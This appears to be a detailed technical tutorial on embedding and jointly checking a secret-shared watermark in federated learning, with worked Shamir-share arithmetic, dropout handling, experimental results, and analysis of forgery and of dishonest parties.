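| 5 | 0.07 | 7 | 21 | 42 | 49 |
| Sum modulo 97 | | 25 | 5 | 10 | 35 |

The server reads 35 as 0.35 and divides by five to get 0.07. Of this, 0.05 is the average of the trained weights and 0.2 × 0.5 / 5 = 0.02 is the mark.

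The submitted values look random, but the hospitals still need to add the pairwise random numbers of secure aggregation. Each hospital uses the same additive share in every round, so a server that saw hospital 1's submissions from two rounds could combine them to cancel the share, leaving a mixture of the hospital's models from those rounds.

Under the strength rule, the mark grows fastest while the model is changing a lot. If the updates shrink to half their size, the strength falls to a quarter once the running average has caught up, because both factors have halved. A value of c that suits one network could also easily be too strong for a bigger one. If every weight changes by the same amount, a network with four times as many weights has an update twice as large, which makes the mark's strength four times as large.

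### Why every party uses the same strength

The shares add up to the key only if every hospital multiplies by the same number, so the hospitals can't simplify the procedure by skipping step 4 and each multiplying its additive share by its own strength. If hospital 2 multiplied its share by 3 and the others by 2, the sum in the table would rise by another 89, from 35 to 124, which is 27 modulo 97. The weight would come out as 0.054 instead of 0.07. The error would differ from weight to weight and be unrelated to the key.

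Weighted averaging causes the same problem. If the server counted hospital 2's submission twice because that hospital has more data, it would also count the hospital's share of the key twice. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) describes a way of weighting that avoids this. Each participant multiplies its own update by its number of training examples, and the server only adds the results and divides by the total number of examples. The hospitals can weight their models this way and then add S·w_k unweighted.

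### Sums in the shares' own field

The submitted values in the table add up to 326. The server gets the correct 35 only if it reduces this sum modulo 97; modulo 100, it would get 26. Secure aggregation also works modulo some number, which in the protocol of Bonawitz and colleagues only has to be large enough for the total to fit. The hospitals should therefore set that number to the prime modulus the dealer used to compute the shares.

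The strength also has to be a whole number. If the hospitals multiplied their five additive shares, which add up to 199, by 0.1 as ordinary decimals, the products would add up to 19.9 instead of the correct 0.5. Working modulo 97 removes the surplus of 194 from the sum of the shares, but multiplying by 0.1 turns that surplus into 19.4, which is not a multiple of 97 and so would not be removed.

Harth-Kitzerow, Suresh and Carle (2025) explain in *SoK* that the fractional part of a fixed-point number doubles in length with each multiplication. Cutting off the surplus digits, known as truncation, is awkward while the numbers are hidden. The embedding step multiplies only once per round, by a publicly known strength, and the server can remove the surplus digits after the hidden numbers have been added up.

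If the key and the strength each have 16 binary digits after the point, the hospitals would encode their weights with 32. For weights no larger than 1, the sum of each encoded weight across five models is at most about 2 × 10¹⁰, which fits modulo 2⁶¹ − 1, the prime that the watermark test already uses. At eight bytes per number, each hospital would upload 88 megabytes per round for a model with 11 million weights, or about 26 gigabytes over 300 rounds, twice as much as with ordinary 32-bit weights.

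### When a party drops out

Suppose hospital 2 loses its connection before its submission arrives. The other four values add up to 239, or 45 modulo 97, and the server calculates a weight of 0.45 / 4 = 0.1125. With the mark intact, the four hospitals should have got 0.0725. The result is wrong because the four remaining shares don't add up to the key.

No error in the small field can exceed 0.48, but in a large field the missing share can leave an error anywhere in the field's range. With the prime 2⁶¹ − 1 and 32 fractional bits, that is up to about 268 million in either direction, or 67 million after the server divides by four. The weights of an image classifier rarely exceed 1, so one round with an error that large would destroy the model.

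The remaining hospitals can still produce the key if they use the Lagrange coefficients for the group that is present. For hospitals 1, 3, 4 and 5, these are 5/2, −5, 5 and −3/2. Their additive shares of the first key entry become 19, 77, 86 and 17, which add to 199, or 5 modulo 97.

This works for any group of at least t hospitals. If only hospitals 1, 2 and 3 take part, their additive shares of the key entry 5 are 81, 17 and 4. If hospital 2 then drops out, the entry 5 becomes −12 and the entry −3 becomes −45. No choice of coefficients can correct this, because two Shamir shares do not determine the key.

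The hospitals need the list of participants before they multiply their shares, but they only find out who dropped out after the upload. Zhu, Wan and Caire (2026) model secure aggregation with the same order of events in *Fundamental Limits of Information-Theoretic Secure Aggregation with User Dropouts in Federated Learning*. When the upload phase ends, the server learns which users are missing, tells the remaining users, and asks them for the information it needs to remove the leftover random numbers. In the protocol of Bonawitz and colleagues, the remaining users supply this from Shamir shares of the missing user's secrets. The server then has the exact sum of the submissions that arrived, but for the hospitals this sum would still contain the wrong multiples of the key shares.

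Two obvious repairs would reveal secrets. The four remaining hospitals could resubmit the same trained models with the right coefficients. But if the server had already recovered the faulty sum, it could subtract it from the new one to get S times hospital 2's additive share. Since S and the coefficients are known, it could then calculate hospital 2's Shamir share. Three such accidents, each with a different hospital, would give the server the whole key. The hospitals could instead send their models first and upload the key shares separately, once they know who is present. The server would then get S times the key by itself and could calculate the key.

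A small group can avoid the problem by fixing the list of participating hospitals early and starting again if it changes. The hospitals already report their strengths before they submit their models, so the list can be taken from these reports. Each hospital uses the coefficients for the hospitals on the list and adds pairwise random numbers that cancel only if every submission arrives. If one is missing, the server sees only random numbers. The hospitals then drop the round and train again from the last complete model, without helping the server remove the random numbers.

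If each hospital fails in 1% of rounds, a group of five loses about 5% of its rounds and needs about 315 attempts to complete 300. A group of 128 would lose 72% and need almost 1,100 attempts.

A larger group could add the key after the upload, while the server removes the random numbers. *Efficient Dropout-resilient Aggregation for Privacy-preserving Machine Learning* (2022) provides the main part of this method. Each client hides its input with a random mask and gives the others Shamir shares of the mask. Each client then adds up the mask shares it holds, and any t of these sums can be used to rebuild the sum of the masks. After agreeing on S, the hospitals could combine this scheme with their key shares as follows.

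1. Each hospital draws a random mask as long as the model, sends the other hospitals Shamir shares of it, and uploads its trained model plus the mask.
2. The server announces whose uploads arrived.
3. Each hospital adds up its shares of those masks, subtracts S times its Shamir share of the key, and sends the server the result.
4. The server rebuilds a secret from any three of these results, which is the sum of the masks minus S times the key. It subtracts this from the sum of the uploads and gets the sum of the models plus S times the key.

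The server never sees the key or the sum of the masks separately. Nobody needs to know during the upload who will still be there afterwards, and a hospital that uploaded too late can still help in step 3. But each hospital must answer only once per round, because a server with answers for two different lists could subtract one total from the other and isolate a single hospital's model. Bonawitz and colleagues therefore require a majority of the participants to respond if the server follows the protocol, and two thirds if it may lie about who dropped out. With five hospitals, the two-thirds threshold requires four to respond for the masks, although three can still be enough to check a model.

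This requires a lot of network traffic. Five hospitals would exchange 20 lists of mask shares in every round, about 350 megabytes per hospital for a model with 11 million weights. Over 300 rounds, this adds up to about 106 gigabytes each. Zhu and colleagues' scheme needs the same 20 lists for five users, and they prove that any scheme of the type they study needs at least half of that to be secure against unlimited computing power. In a group of 128, each party would send 11 gigabytes per round. Bonawitz and colleagues avoid most of this traffic by sharing short seeds and expanding them into long masks, but masks made this way cannot simply be added up in shared form.

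Dropouts do far less damage in the dealer-free version, where each party keeps a contribution drawn from a bell curve. If one of five parties is missing, the round still adds about four fifths of the usual mark, because each contribution is a small part of the key rather than a random number from a huge field. But for the same reason, a single hospital could test a model using only its own contribution.

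### Why separate marks fade

Each party could embed its own key, which would avoid the need for shares and coefficients. No key would then depend on another party being present, but averaging would weaken every mark.

Suppose each of K parties pushes its model in the direction of its own random key, τ_1 to τ_K, with the same strength s. The average moves by

(s/K)(τ_1 + τ_2 + … + τ_K).

When party 1 tests the model, it multiplies this change by τ_1, weight by weight, and adds up the products. For a model with 11 million weights, the same calculation gives about 11 million for τ_1 with itself, but typically only a few thousand, positive or negative, for two independent keys. The other parties' marks therefore hardly affect party 1's test, which detects its own mark at 1/K of the original strength.

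Bakr and colleagues describe the fading as 1/√K. This is the rate at which the combined mark shrinks, because independent directions partly cancel. A party's own score falls faster, because only about 1/√K of the combined mark lies along its key.

A common key avoids this because all the pushes point the same way. He and Joshi chose a common key because isolated marks are harder to detect after the server mixes the updates.

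Other designs keep separate marks and protect them from the averaging. In *Traceable Black-Box Watermarks for Federated Learning*, the server averages only one region of the network and reserves a second region for each client's own mark. Unlike a common mark, this would also show which hospital leaked a copy. But the server inserts the marks, so the hospitals would have to trust it with them.

*FLClear* trains the network so that running it in reverse from a client's secret vector produces a picture chosen by that client. The reproduced pictures consistently scored above 0.9 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. Each client can check its mark alone, so the design does not require a threshold number of clients to cooperate.

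Researchers are also still studying separate marks for language models. In *Watermark Robustness and Radioactivity May Be at Odds in Federated Learning* (2025), clients watermark the text they train on, and the signal passes into the shared model. The paper finds that a server can remove the mark by filtering out the watermarked updates as outliers. *Watermarking for Byzantine Robust LLM Training* (2026) explicitly aims to keep marks with different keys from weakening one another. Its detection test is black-box, which the hospitals would like, but the suggested standard of evidence is a p-value below 0.05. An unmarked model would meet that standard about one time in twenty, compared with about three times in 100,000 for a z-score of 4.

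### What the experiments found

Bakr and colleagues tested their system on ResNet-18, a common image classifier, which they trained from scratch on three sets of small images, CIFAR-10 (10 categories), CIFAR-100 (100 categories) and Tiny ImageNet (200 categories). They used between 4 and 128 clients and trained for 300 rounds, with every client going through its data once per round. They ran each experiment with three random seeds.

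For comparison, they gave each client its own key and embedded it with the same rule. This baseline used c = 0.1, four times the strength used for the shared key (c = 0.025). Its z-score was below 4 with 16 or more clients, while the shared key's z-score stayed above 4 even with 128, the most they tried.

This is about what the 1/K rule predicts. For example, if the shared key scored 12, a separate key with four times the strength would score about 12 with 4 clients, 6 with 8 and 3 with 16.

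Bakr and colleagues call the comparison conservative because the baseline has the larger c. That is true for small groups, but in larger ones the separate marks partly cancel, so the same c changes the weights less and the baseline could use a larger c. At 16 clients the two methods change the weights by about the same amount, and at 128 the baseline could use a c of up to about 0.28. By the same arithmetic it would still score only about 1, so the conclusion holds.

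The accuracy lost because of the mark depends on c. With 32 clients, the classifiers labelled the following percentages of test images correctly, with the spread across runs after the ± sign.

| Images | No mark | c = 0.025 | c = 0.05 | c = 0.075 | c = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.08 ± 0.53 | 87.93 ± 0.65 | 87.62 ± 0.49 | 87.36 ± 0.13 | 86.89 ± 0.32 |
| CIFAR-100 | 61.33 ± 1.56 | 61.31 ± 0.78 | 60.47 ± 0.58 | 59.55 ± 0.98 | 58.80 ± 1.08 |
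| Tiny ImageNet | 53.98 ± 0.88 | 53.67 ± 0.52 | 53.51 ± 0.75 | 53.45 ± 0.68 | 52.59 ± 0.49 |

At c = 0.025 the accuracy losses are 0.15, 0.02 and 0.31 percentage points, all smaller than the spread across runs. Three runs are too few to distinguish losses this small from chance, so the mark may not reduce accuracy at this strength, or it may reduce it by a few tenths of a point. At c = 0.1 the losses are 1.2, 2.5 and 1.4 points, too large to attribute to chance. A higher c also raises the z-score, so the group can trade accuracy for a stronger mark. But the mark already passes the test at 0.025, so there is little reason to go higher unless the hospitals expect a determined thief.

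The text and table of the February 2026 version give different losses. At c = 0.1, the losses in the text are 4.6 points on CIFAR-100 and 2.5 on Tiny ImageNet, almost twice the differences in the table. At c = 0.025, the text and table differ by at most 0.2 points, so the recommendation to use that strength does not depend on which is right.

The experiments provide more evidence about the mark than about the protocol. Bakr and colleagues ran all the training on a single graphics card with simulated clients, so their results do not show how the system handles slow connections or missing parties. The clients also held little data. With 128 of them, each had about 310 of the 40,000 CIFAR images used for training, whereas a hospital would have many thousands of X-rays and would take more training steps between rounds of averaging.

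In the February experiments, the clients' data were also random samples from the same collection. Real hospitals differ in their patients, their scanners and the number of images they hold, so their updates would differ in size and direction, and the server would probably weight them. The mark seems likely to survive these differences, because the common strength should handle updates of different sizes and the mark does not depend on anyone's data. In their May 2026 revision, Bakr and colleagues added experiments with uneven data and with fine-tuning language models, and they report that the mark remains detectable with minimal loss of accuracy.

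## Checking a suspect model without rebuilding the key

Suppose a court has ordered the company to hand over the weights of its diagnostic tool. Three hospitals can test it without rebuilding the key, because the core of the test uses only multiplication and addition. In the procedure of Bakr and colleagues, each hospital runs the test with its own share in place of the key and gets one number, its partial result. The Lagrange coefficients that combine three shares into the key also combine the three partial results into the total that the test would have given with the whole key.

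### One number from each hospital

Let θ be the suspect model's weights, τ the key, s_i the list of shares that hospital i holds, and λ_i that hospital's Lagrange coefficient. Every key entry is a weighted sum of the matching shares, so for hospitals 1, 2 and 3 the whole key is τ = λ_1 s_1 + λ_2 s_2 + λ_3 s_3. Multiplying both sides by the weights, entry by entry, and adding up the products gives

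⟨θ, τ⟩ = λ_1 ⟨θ, s_1⟩ + λ_2 ⟨θ, s_2⟩ + λ_3 ⟨θ, s_3⟩ (modulo the prime).

Each term on the right needs only one hospital's shares. The identity holds for any coalition of at least t parties, using that coalition's coefficients.

Suppose the suspect model has weights 0.4 and 0.2, which the hospitals write in tenths as (4, 2). The key is still (5, −3).

| Hospital | Share of the entry 5 | Share of the entry −3 | 4 × first + 2 × second | Partial result (modulo 97) |
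|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 20 | 148 | 51 |
| 2 | 59 | 83 | 402 | 14 |
| 3 | 4 | 89 | 194 | 0 |
| 4 | 56 | 38 | 300 | 9 |
| 5 | 21 | 27 | 138 | 41 |

Hospitals 1, 2 and 3 have the coefficients 3, −3 and 1, so they get 3 × 51 − 3 × 14 + 0 = 111, which is 14 modulo 97. Hospitals 3, 4 and 5 have the coefficients 10, −15 and 6, so they get 10 × 0 − 15 × 9 + 6 × 41 = 111, which is also 14 modulo 97. Someone with the whole key would calculate 4 × 5 − 2 × 3 = 14. The total is in hundredths, so it stands for 0.14.

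A partial result takes up eight bytes, whereas a share of the key for a model with 11 million weights takes up 88 megabytes. But the hospitals must all use exactly the same rounded weights. If hospital 2 rounded the second weight to 3 while the others used 2, its partial result would be 0 instead of 14. The three hospitals would then get 56, which they would read as −41, although the correct total is 14 with one rounding and 11 with the other. To prevent this, the hospitals can code the file once and compare a hash of it, a short fingerprint, before they start.

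The hospitals do not need to know in advance who will take part. During training, each hospital had to multiply its share by its coefficient before uploading, so a missing hospital spoiled the sum. In the test, each hospital sends its plain partial result, and whoever adds them up applies the coefficients afterwards. If hospital 2 fails to answer, hospital 4 can replace it without hospitals 1 and 3 recalculating anything. *FIPS 204-Compatible Threshold ML-DSA via Shamir Nonce DKG* (2026) uses the same order for a standard kind of digital signature, where the signers leave out the coefficients and a combiner applies them. It does so because the coefficients are large, up to 12,870 for a group of 16, but their size does not matter for the watermark test.

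### When the total outgrows the field

With the weights (20, 2), the total should be 20 × 5 − 2 × 3 = 94. Hospitals 1, 2 and 3 get the partial results 95, 85 and 64, which combine to 94. But the hospitals work modulo 97 and treat values above 48 as negative, so they read 94 as −3.

The prime must therefore be more than twice the largest absolute value the total can have. To bound the total, the hospitals can add the absolute values of the coded weights and multiply the sum by the largest possible key entry. For the weights (20, 2) and key entries of at most 5, the bound is 22 × 5 = 110, so any prime above 220 works.

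The dealer has to choose the prime before anyone has seen a suspect model. The prime 2⁶¹ − 1 is large enough for 11 million weights no larger than 1, but a thief can make the weights larger without changing the model's predictions. ResNet-18 uses batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's output to a standard range, so a thief can multiply a layer's weights by 1,000 and adjust the stored averages to match. The hospitals can see the weights, so they can calculate the bound before the test. If it is too high, they divide all the weights by the same number. This does not affect the score, which depends on the direction of the weights, not their size.

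### From the total to a z-score

To remove the effect of size, the test converts the total to a cosine,

cos(θ, τ) = ⟨θ, τ⟩ / (‖θ‖ ‖τ‖),

where ‖θ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The cosine is 1 if the weights are exactly proportional to the key and close to 0 if a long list of weights has nothing to do with it. For the weights (4, 2) and the key (5, −3), it is 14 / (√20 × √34), or about 0.54.

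Anyone with the suspect model can calculate ‖θ‖, but ‖τ‖ depends on the secret key. The key entries come from a standard normal distribution, so for a model with d weights ‖τ‖ is close to √d. With 11 million weights, the two typically differ by about 0.02%. The hospitals can therefore use √d in place of ‖τ‖ and need no further secret arithmetic.

Bakr and colleagues measured how much the cosine varies when there is no mark. On each of three image sets, they trained five unmarked ResNet-18 classifiers and compared each one with 2,000 random vectors, which stood in for keys. The average of the 10,000 cosines for each set was within 0.0001 of zero. The standard deviation was 0.0101 for CIFAR-10 and 0.0089 for both CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, and the cosines closely followed a bell curve. The hospitals can use this average and standard deviation to turn the suspect model's cosine into a z-score.

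The false-positive rate at a z-score of 4, about 3.2 in 100,000, comes from the formula for the bell curve. Bakr and colleagues could not have measured it with 10,000 cosines, which would contain only about 0.3 false positives on average. The formula is still a good guide, because the cosine is a sum of many small independent terms, and such sums closely follow a bell curve. Hospitals that tested a thousand unrelated models would have about a 3% chance of at least one false alarm.

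### Where the spread comes from

The measured standard deviations are about thirty times larger than expected for a single cosine over all the weights. A random vector with normally distributed entries is equally likely to point in any direction. Its squared cosines with d perpendicular axes add up to 1, so each is 1/d on average. The cosine with any fixed list of d weights therefore has a standard deviation of 1/√d, which is 0.0003 for the 11 million weights of ResNet-18. A standard deviation of 0.0101 would fit a list of about 9,800 weights, and 0.0089 would fit about 12,600.

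In the February 2026 version of their paper, Bakr and colleagues describe a single cosine between the model and the key. They do not explain the difference there or on their project page. The key might cover only about 10,000 of the weights. But the networks for the three sets of images differ only in their last layer, which grows with the number of categories, so it is hard to see why the number of covered weights would rise by 2,800 between 10 and 100 categories and then stay the same between 100 and 200.

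A different calculation reproduces all three figures. PyTorch, the software that Bakr and colleagues used, stores ResNet-18 as 62 separate arrays of weights. The largest has 2.4 million numbers, and one has only as many numbers as there are image categories. If a program calculates one cosine for each array and then averages the 62 results, the standard deviation is

√(1/d_1 + 1/d_2 + … + 1/d_62) / 62,

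where d_1 to d_62 are the sizes of the arrays.

| Images | Categories | Measured by Bakr and colleagues | One cosine over all weights | Average of 62 cosines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.0101 | 0.0003 | 0.0101 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 0.0089 | 0.0003 | 0.0089 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 0.0089 | 0.0003 | 0.0088 |

The small difference for Tiny ImageNet is within the error of measuring a standard deviation from 10,000 cosines. The tests probably used an average of this kind, although Bakr and colleagues do not mention one.

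The hospitals can also run this version of the test with their shares. They divide each array of the suspect model by its own length, by the square root of its size and by 62, and calculate one weighted sum as before. The square root of the size approximates the length of that part of the key. It is less accurate for an array of ten numbers, where it is typically off by about a fifth, but this changes the z-score by only about 0.1. The rescaled weights are tiny, so the hospitals need about 40 binary digits after the point instead of 16. The total still fits modulo 2⁶¹ − 1, because an average of cosines cannot be much larger than 1.

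Averaging protects the test against a thief who enlarges one array, because each array is divided by its own length. In a single cosine over all the weights, the enlarged array would hide the mark in the others. But averaging also makes the test less sensitive, because an array of 64 numbers, whose cosine is mostly noise, counts as much as one with 2.4 million. A single cosine would lower the passing score from about 0.04 to about 0.0012, and the hospitals could probably detect a much fainter mark.

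A dishonest party could use the more sensitive test as well. In a group of 128 that creates its key without a dealer, a party's own contribution resembles the full key too weakly to be useful when the full key scores 10. If a more sensitive test raised the full key's score to 100, the party could expect its own contribution to score about 9, which is enough to check models alone.

### What the hospitals learn from one another

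If the dealer computed the shares in a field with uniformly random coefficients, and fewer than t hospitals collude, they learn nothing about the key except what the total reveals, even though each hospital uses its entire share to calculate its partial result. This assumes that every hospital calculates its partial result correctly. Protecting against hospitals that lie requires other defences.

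The partial results are themselves Shamir shares of the total. Each key entry has its own secret polynomial, and multiplying these by the suspect model's weights and adding them up gives a new polynomial. For the weights (4, 2), it is

4 × (5 + 17x + 5x²) + 2 × (−3 + 3x + 20x²) = 14 + 74x + 60x² (modulo 97).

Its value at zero is the total, 14, and its values at 1 to 5 are the partial results of the five hospitals.

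Suppose hospitals 1 and 2 want to learn about the key from hospital 3's message. They know their own partial results, 51 and 14, and they are entitled to know the total, 14. Only one polynomial of degree at most 2 passes through these three points, so they can calculate that its value at 3, which is hospital 3's partial result, is 0. They therefore learn nothing from the message beyond what they could work out from the total.

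If hospital 1 is the only curious one, it sees partial results from both of the others, which it cannot calculate from its own partial result and the total. The coefficient of x² in the new polynomial is a weighted sum of uniformly random numbers, so it is also uniformly random unless all the weights are zero. It is independent of the key and of hospital 1's share. Hospital 1 could therefore draw a partial result for hospital 2 at random, calculate the matching one for hospital 3, and get a pair with the same probability distribution as the real one.

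Cryptographers call this a simulation argument. *Pivot* (2026), a threshold protocol for a different kind of keyed function, relies on the secrecy of Shamir shares in the same way.

The total reveals something about the key. In the example, the hospitals learn that four times the first key entry plus twice the second is 14 modulo 97, which reduces the possible keys from 9,409 to 97. For a real model, they get one equation with 11 million unknowns. The best estimate of the key from this equation is a scaled copy of the suspect model. A thief who subtracted it from the model would shrink every weight by the same factor, which leaves the cosine unchanged. A single check is therefore harmless, but many checks on specially chosen models would not be.

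The hospitals could also hide the total and reveal only whether the model passes. They would then have to compare the hidden total with the pass mark. A comparison is not a weighted sum, so they cannot do it by working separately on their shares.

### Which other checks can use shares

The parties can split among themselves any check that uses the key only in a weighted sum. They can first process the suspect model however they like, since all of them can see it.

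*Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* (2024) describes such a mark for models that write text. The owner adds a small random number to the bias of every neuron in the last layer, which slightly raises or lowers the probability of each token (a word or part of a word). The list of these numbers is the key. A checker who has the weights subtracts the original model's biases from the suspect model's, multiplies each difference by the matching number in the key, and adds up the results. A checker who has only text can approximate this sum by adding up the key's numbers for the distinct tokens in the text.

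Both versions work with shares. If the key (5, −3) had one entry for each token in a two-token vocabulary, and a text contained each token once, hospitals 1, 2 and 3 would each add their two shares and send the sums 47, 45 and 93. They would then calculate 3 × 47 − 3 × 45 + 93 = 99, which is 2 modulo 97, the sum of 5 and −3. The owners of a language model could use this as a threshold check that needs only the model's output, but it does not help with a classifier of X-rays. They would have to refuse very short texts, because the total for a one-token text is that token's key entry.

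Some marks hide a string of bits in the weights. In *FedIPR*, each bit is the sign of a weighted sum, and each sum has its own row of secret numbers. With 179 bits and 896 channels, the key consists of about 160,000 numbers. The hospitals could share them as usual, and each hospital would send 179 partial results per check. Each check would show them all 179 sums, and each sum gives one equation for its row of 896 secret numbers, so 896 checks on different models would be enough to reveal the key. To see only the bits, the hospitals would have to find the signs of the sums while keeping the sums hidden, which again requires comparisons.

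*Hashed Watermark as a Filter* (2025) also requires the bits to be the hash of the key. This makes forgery harder, because a forger cannot choose the bits freely and then look for a key that produces them in someone else's model. But hash functions scramble their input, so the hashes of three shares have no useful relation to the hash of the key.

To hash the key without rebuilding it, the hospitals would need general secure computation, which calculates any function of shared numbers by breaking it down into additions and multiplications. The hospitals must exchange messages to multiply two secret numbers, and the common hash function SHA-256 takes more than 20,000 such multiplications for every 64 bytes, or several hundred million for a one-megabyte key. A trusted dealer could instead calculate the hash once, before deleting the key, and publish the hash.

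**Secret trigger inputs.** The usual black-box check for classifiers tests whether a model gives the planted labels for secret trigger pictures. *An Information Asymmetry Game for Trigger-based DNN Model Watermarking* (2025) defines this check in general terms. The hospitals could divide the trigger pictures into shares pixel by pixel, but a model behind a web page needs a complete picture, so they would have to rebuild every picture they send, and the company would see it.

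If the hospitals have the weights, they can run the suspect model on the secret-shared pictures themselves. Each hospital can use its own shares to calculate the layers that multiply pixels by known weights and add the products, apart from trimming surplus digits. Between these layers, however, the network replaces negative numbers with zero, and a hospital cannot tell from its share whether the hidden number is negative. ResNet-18 applies this step about 557,000 times to a 32-by-32-pixel picture, so a test with 100 pictures would need about 56 million secure comparisons, while the weighted sum needs one number from each hospital.

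### Marked text and keys in the exponent

Most watermarks for AI-generated text use a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (2026) describes a general design in which the function takes the key, a few preceding tokens and a candidate for the next token, and returns a score that the model uses when choosing the next token. A detector with the same key recalculates the scores and tests whether the text contains more favoured tokens than chance would explain.

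In practice, the function is often a fast hash. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) uses one that multiplies the key and the token numbers by large primes, adds the results and then applies XORShift, which combines a number with a shifted copy of its binary digits. Key shares would work for the multiplication and addition, but not for XORShift.

Suppose the function changes each binary digit to 1 if it differs from the digit on its left and to 0 otherwise, treating a missing digit as 0. The key 5, which is 101 in binary, becomes 7, which is 111. The shares of hospitals 1, 2 and 3 change from 27, 59 and 4 to 22, 38 and 6. Combining the new shares with the Lagrange coefficients gives 3 × 22 − 3 × 38 + 6 = −42, which is 55 modulo 97, not 7.

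A group therefore needs a function that lets anyone calculate the output for the sum of two keys from the outputs for each key. Cryptographers call such functions key-homomorphic. *OPA* (2024) cites a proof that any key-homomorphic pseudorandom function can be turned into a distributed one, which a large enough group can evaluate from shares of the key.

Raising a number to a secret power has this property, because h^a × h^b = h^(a+b). The Lagrange coefficients become exponents:

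h^k = (h^k_1)^λ_1 × (h^k_2)^λ_2 × (h^k_3)^λ_3,

where k is the key and k_1, k_2 and k_3 are its shares.

For example, the powers of 16 modulo 389 repeat after 97 steps, so their exponents can be reduced modulo 97. If the key is 5, the correct output for h = 16 is 16⁵, which is 221 modulo 389. Hospitals 1, 2 and 3 have the shares 27, 59 and 4 and return 16²⁷ = 175, 16⁵⁹ = 303 and 16⁴ = 184. Combining these results with the coefficients 3, −3 and 1 gives 175³ × 184 / 303³, which is also 221 modulo 389, without anyone rebuilding the key.

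With numbers this small, anyone could find a hospital's share by trying all 97 exponents. Real systems use groups with about 2²⁵² elements, where nobody knows a practical way to find the exponent with an ordinary computer. These partial results are therefore secure only if the attacker's computing power is limited, whereas those of the weighted sum are secure regardless.

*VOW* (Luan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of function to mark text. The system lets an organisation check whether a document came from a particular AI provider without showing the provider the document. The key determines which three-token sequences count as "green", about half of the total, and the model prefers tokens that complete a green sequence when it writes. The check has four steps.

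1. The organisation lists the different combinations in the text. It hashes each of them to a group element h, raises h to a random power r and sends h^r to the provider. The provider cannot recognise the combination, because h^r looks random.
2. The provider raises each number to the power of its key k and returns h^(rk), together with a proof that it used the key to which it had committed.
3. The organisation checks the proof and removes r, which leaves h^k. It hashes this value, and the result shows whether the combination is green.
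4. The organisation counts the green combinations. Out of 200, about 100 would be green by chance, and the text passes with about 131 or more.

At this pass mark, the system detected 99.4% of marked 200-token texts and wrongly flagged 6 out of a million unmarked texts, where the formula predicts 10. Calculating the result for a 500-token text took 62 milliseconds, and the messages were about 13.5 times the size of the text. But the mark depends on exact sequences of tokens, so when another language model paraphrased the texts, the system detected fewer than 10% of them, even with a much more lenient pass mark of 1 in 100.

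Luan and colleagues designed VOW for a single key holder, but its function is easy to divide among several. The key k appears only in the exponent in step 2, and the organisation does all the hashing before and after that step. Five key holders could each have a Shamir share k_i and return h^(r k_i). The organisation would combine any three answers with the Lagrange coefficients and then remove r as before. Each holder would have to prove that it used its own share, since a proof for a single public key would not cover the separate answers.

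Cryptographers already use this method for other purposes. *TOPPSS* (Jarecki, Kiayias and colleagues, 2017) introduced threshold functions of this kind to protect secrets with a password. The blog post *Some quick notes on t-OPRFs* explains the same idea for password servers, where the client collects enough partial answers and combines them with Shamir's method. SecureDNA, described in *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (2024), gives each of its key holders a Shamir share of the key to such a function. The software library *liboprf* offers a threshold version and distributed key generation, and follows the draft of the standard that Luan and colleagues used. Quantum computers could break functions that rely on hidden exponents, and *Pivot* describes a threshold version built on different mathematics.

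Dividing the key is harder when the model needs it to write. The hospitals' mark stays in the weights, so nobody needs the key while the model is in use, but VOW needs the key for every new token. The next combination depends on the token before it, so a model with a divided key would have to contact the key holders at least once per token. A 20-millisecond exchange would nearly double the 25 milliseconds that the test model needed for a token without a mark. A provider would probably keep a complete key for writing and divide only a copy for detection, so the threshold would apply to the detectors but not to the provider.

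*Multi-Designated Detector Watermarking for Language Models* (2024) describes a scheme that gives each chosen detector its own secret key, so any one of them can check a text alone. This corresponds to a threshold of one.

A check with VOW also reveals more than a check of the hospitals' model, because the organisation learns which combinations are green. Luan and colleagues used these answers to forge marked text without the key. At each position, they asked whether the most likely next token was green and, if not, whether the second most likely was. They chose the first green one, or the most likely token if neither was green. All 1,000 forged texts passed, with an average of 1.5 questions per token.

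Dividing the key would not prevent this, because the key holders would answer the forger's questions just as a single provider would. They could not recognise the forgery from the content, because r hides it. But they could limit how many requests they accept from each client, since a forger who works this way needs about 450 separate requests for a text of 300 tokens, while an honest check sends all its questions in one batch.

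## False shares, disputed results and proof for outsiders

Hospital 2 might want a particular result from a check because it does business with the accused company or competes with it. Bakr and colleagues leave such cases aside by assuming that every party follows the protocol, even if some secretly pool their shares.

On the suspect model with weights (4, 2), hospitals 1, 2 and 3 should report the partial results 51, 14 and 0, which combine to a total of 14. If hospital 2 reports 15 instead of 14, the total becomes 3 × 51 − 3 × 15 + 0 = 108, or 11 modulo 97. The Lagrange coefficients are public, so hospital 2 knows that adding 1 to its number lowers the total by 3. If it hears the other two numbers first, it can choose the total. Reporting 51 makes the total 0 and clears the company, while reporting 12 raises the total to 20 and makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

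In a field as large as 2⁶¹ − 1, a carelessly chosen false number would nearly always give an impossible cosine, far above 1, but a dishonest hospital can avoid this by doing the arithmetic first. Each hospital could publish a hash of its number and some random padding before anyone reveals a number. This stops the last hospital to reveal its number from choosing the total, but any hospital can still shift the total by a known amount. A hospital that knows roughly what a marked model scores could use this to clear a company.

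### Four values reveal a lie, five reveal the liar

Three hospitals cannot detect a lie by comparing results, because some parabola fits any three numbers. Honest partial results all lie on one polynomial of degree at most t − 1, so a fourth hospital's number must fall on the parabola through the first three. For hospitals 1 to 4, this means the fourth number equals the first, minus three times the second, plus three times the third. The honest numbers satisfy this formula, since 51 − 42 + 0 = 9. If hospital 2 reports 15, the formula gives 6, which doesn't match hospital 4's 9.

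The four hospitals now know that someone's number is wrong, but not whose. If they leave out hospital 1, 2, 3 or 4, the remaining three numbers give totals of 20, 14, 12 and 11 respectively, and the hospitals can't tell that 14 is the correct one.

With a fifth number, the hospitals can identify the false one by leaving out each hospital in turn and testing whether the other four numbers lie on one parabola. In the table, r₁ to r₅ are the reported numbers 51, 15, 0, 9 and 41.

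| Hospital left out | Sum that must be 0 | Result modulo 97 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | r₂ − 3r₃ + 3r₄ − r₅ | 1 |
| 2 | r₁ − 6r₃ + 8r₄ − 3r₅ | 0 |
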